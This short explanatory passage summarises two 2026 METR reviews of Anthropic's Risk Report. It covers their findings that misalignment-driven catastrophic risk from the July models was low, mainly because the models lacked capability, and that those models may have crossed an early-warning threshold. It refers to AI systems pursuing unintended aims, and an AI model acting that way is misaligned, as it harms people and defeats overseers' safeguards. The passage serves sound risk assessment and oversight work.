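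METR's reviews are about present danger. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims nobody intended. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

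In November, METR had much more access to the company's data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Neither review puts a limit on future models. If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, the next one needs a new assessment. Anthropic has released more capable models since July.
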